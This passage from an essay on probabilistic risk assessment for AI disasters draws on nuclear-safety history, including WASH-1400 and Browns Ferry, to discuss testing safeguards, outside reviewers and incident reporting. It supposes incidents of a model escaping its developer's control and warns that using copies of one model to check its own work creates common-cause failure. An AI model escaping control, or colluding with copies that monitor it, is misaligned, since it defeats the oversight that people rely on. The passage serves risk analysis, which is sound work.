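Counting uses instead of years doesn't lower the upper limit. Suppose a model has a billion conversations in a day without causing a disaster. The upper limit is then 3 disasters per billion conversations. At the same level of use, that is 3 a day, which is also what 3/T gives when T is one day.

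Engineers can estimate much lower frequencies by testing the parts of a system separately. Suppose a disaster requires three safeguards to fail at once, and each fails in 1 percent of cases. For each safeguard, 300 tests without a failure are enough to support the 1 percent figure, since the same rule gives a limit of 3/300. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in one case in a million. Confirming that figure by testing the whole system would take about 3 million tests.

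A common cause of failure can invalidate this calculation. If a single flaw disables all three safeguards in one case in 1,000, the combined failure is about 1,000 times as frequent as the multiplication suggests. A run of 300 tests would have a 74 percent chance of missing the flaw. The treatment of common causes was one of the weaknesses that Lewis and colleagues found in the reactor study. An AI developer would have a similar problem if it used copies of one model to do a task and to check the work. Any claim that an AI disaster is extremely rare therefore depends on evidence that the safeguards fail independently, as well as evidence that each one works.

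### Outside reviewers

Accident records can't establish whether the reported probabilities are accurate, so readers of a curve would have to rely on people who had checked the reasoning behind it. In late 2026 Anthropic gave staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to its employees and internal data, and OpenAI separately agreed to have embedded assessors.

Reviewers inside a company could investigate what a published curve would not show, including which scenarios the company had considered and dropped, and whether the tests behind an estimate had revealed everything a model could do. They could also collect private estimates from employees and compare them with the published ones. If the company reported a probability of 1 in 100,000 but most of the staff who worked on the problem believed it was 1 in 1,000, the public would have good reason not to trust the curve.

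However, some of the evidence is outside the company. Koessler and colleagues point out that developers know what their models can do, while governments have intelligence on who might want to misuse them. A reviewer with access only to the company's evidence could check the chance that an attack succeeds but not the number of attempts.

Reviewers also need to be independent. Jackson and colleagues recommend that an organisation should not audit a developer it also sells services to, and suggest assigning evaluators at random so that companies cannot choose lenient ones. They propose that developers build a basic risk model and that evaluators be free to challenge it with other information.

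Reviewing quickly is harder. Lewis and colleagues spent a year on their review and finished it nearly three years after WASH-1400 came out. The reactors were still running, so the findings remained useful. By the end of a year-long review of an AI model, the company would probably have replaced the model several times. Reviewers could work faster if the company kept the structure of its risk model and changed only the estimates that a new release affected.

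### Precursors and published assumptions

A precursor is an incident that could have become a disaster but did not. Precursors are more common than disasters, so they provide evidence sooner. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama burned for seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables, but the operators shut the reactors down. Rasmussen's team used the incident to estimate how likely such a fire was to damage a reactor core.

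The calculation for AI could work the same way. Suppose that over ten years there were five incidents in which a model escaped its developer's control, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to at least 50 deaths. The estimated frequency of such disasters would be 5/10 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 2,000 a year, which is two and a half times the British limit. The number of incidents comes from observation, but someone still has to estimate the 1 in 1,000. A developer that thought its safeguards were excellent might say 1 in 100,000, and the same five incidents would then give a frequency of 1 in 200,000 a year, well below the limit.

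The count is reliable only if companies report their incidents. Jackson and colleagues found that near misses involving AI are poorly documented. They cite NASA's reporting system for aviation, which was set up because airlines hesitated to send such information directly to regulators. They also recommend legal protection for companies that report in good faith. Without that protection, a company that looked harder for problems could end up with a worse curve and more lawsuits than one that didn't look.

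Developers could also publish the assumptions behind each estimate, along with their evidence for each assumption and their confidence in it. Jackson and colleagues suggest tracking these assumptions and revising the risk model when one fails, for instance after a new kind of attack or the release of a more capable AI model. Experiments can test some steps in the risk model directly. Researchers can give novices a hacking task, let only some of them use an AI model, and compare the difference in success with the risk model's estimate. This would test the estimate of how much AI helps novices, but not the estimates of the number of attackers or deaths.

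Some details would be dangerous to publish, because a precise account of how to cause a disaster could help someone do it. Jackson and colleagues favour sharing the general structure of a risk model widely and giving the sensitive numbers only to trusted technical bodies. The public would then have to trust those bodies for the estimates that matter most in the tail.

### Ranking before limits

After 1979, American regulators used probabilistic methods to compare accidents before they trusted the absolute numbers. The ammonia exercise also suggests that analysts can agree on a ranking even when they disagree on the frequencies. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that two AI risk models may produce very different estimates of yearly damage but show the same safeguard reducing it most, which can be enough to decide where to spend money.

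Rankings of scenarios are less dependable in the tail. In the earlier example of a developer with three scenarios, the third was a loss of control whose frequency had a 90 percent range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 a year. At 10 deaths, there is only a 2 percent chance that this scenario contributes more than faulty medical advice, the most frequent one. At 100,000 deaths, the median estimate puts the biological attack ahead of loss of control, but there is a 39 percent chance that the order is reversed, even if the developer knows the frequency of the attack exactly. Using the ranking to decide which of these two to work on would therefore be only a little better than choosing at random.

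Regulators could test how consistently different teams rank AI accident scenarios by repeating the ammonia exercise with an AI system. They would give several teams the same system, test results and internal documents, and ask each for a full curve. If the teams agreed on the order of the scenarios but not on their frequencies, developers could use the curves to set priorities. A limit line would make sense only at death tolls where most of the teams' curves fell on the same side of it.
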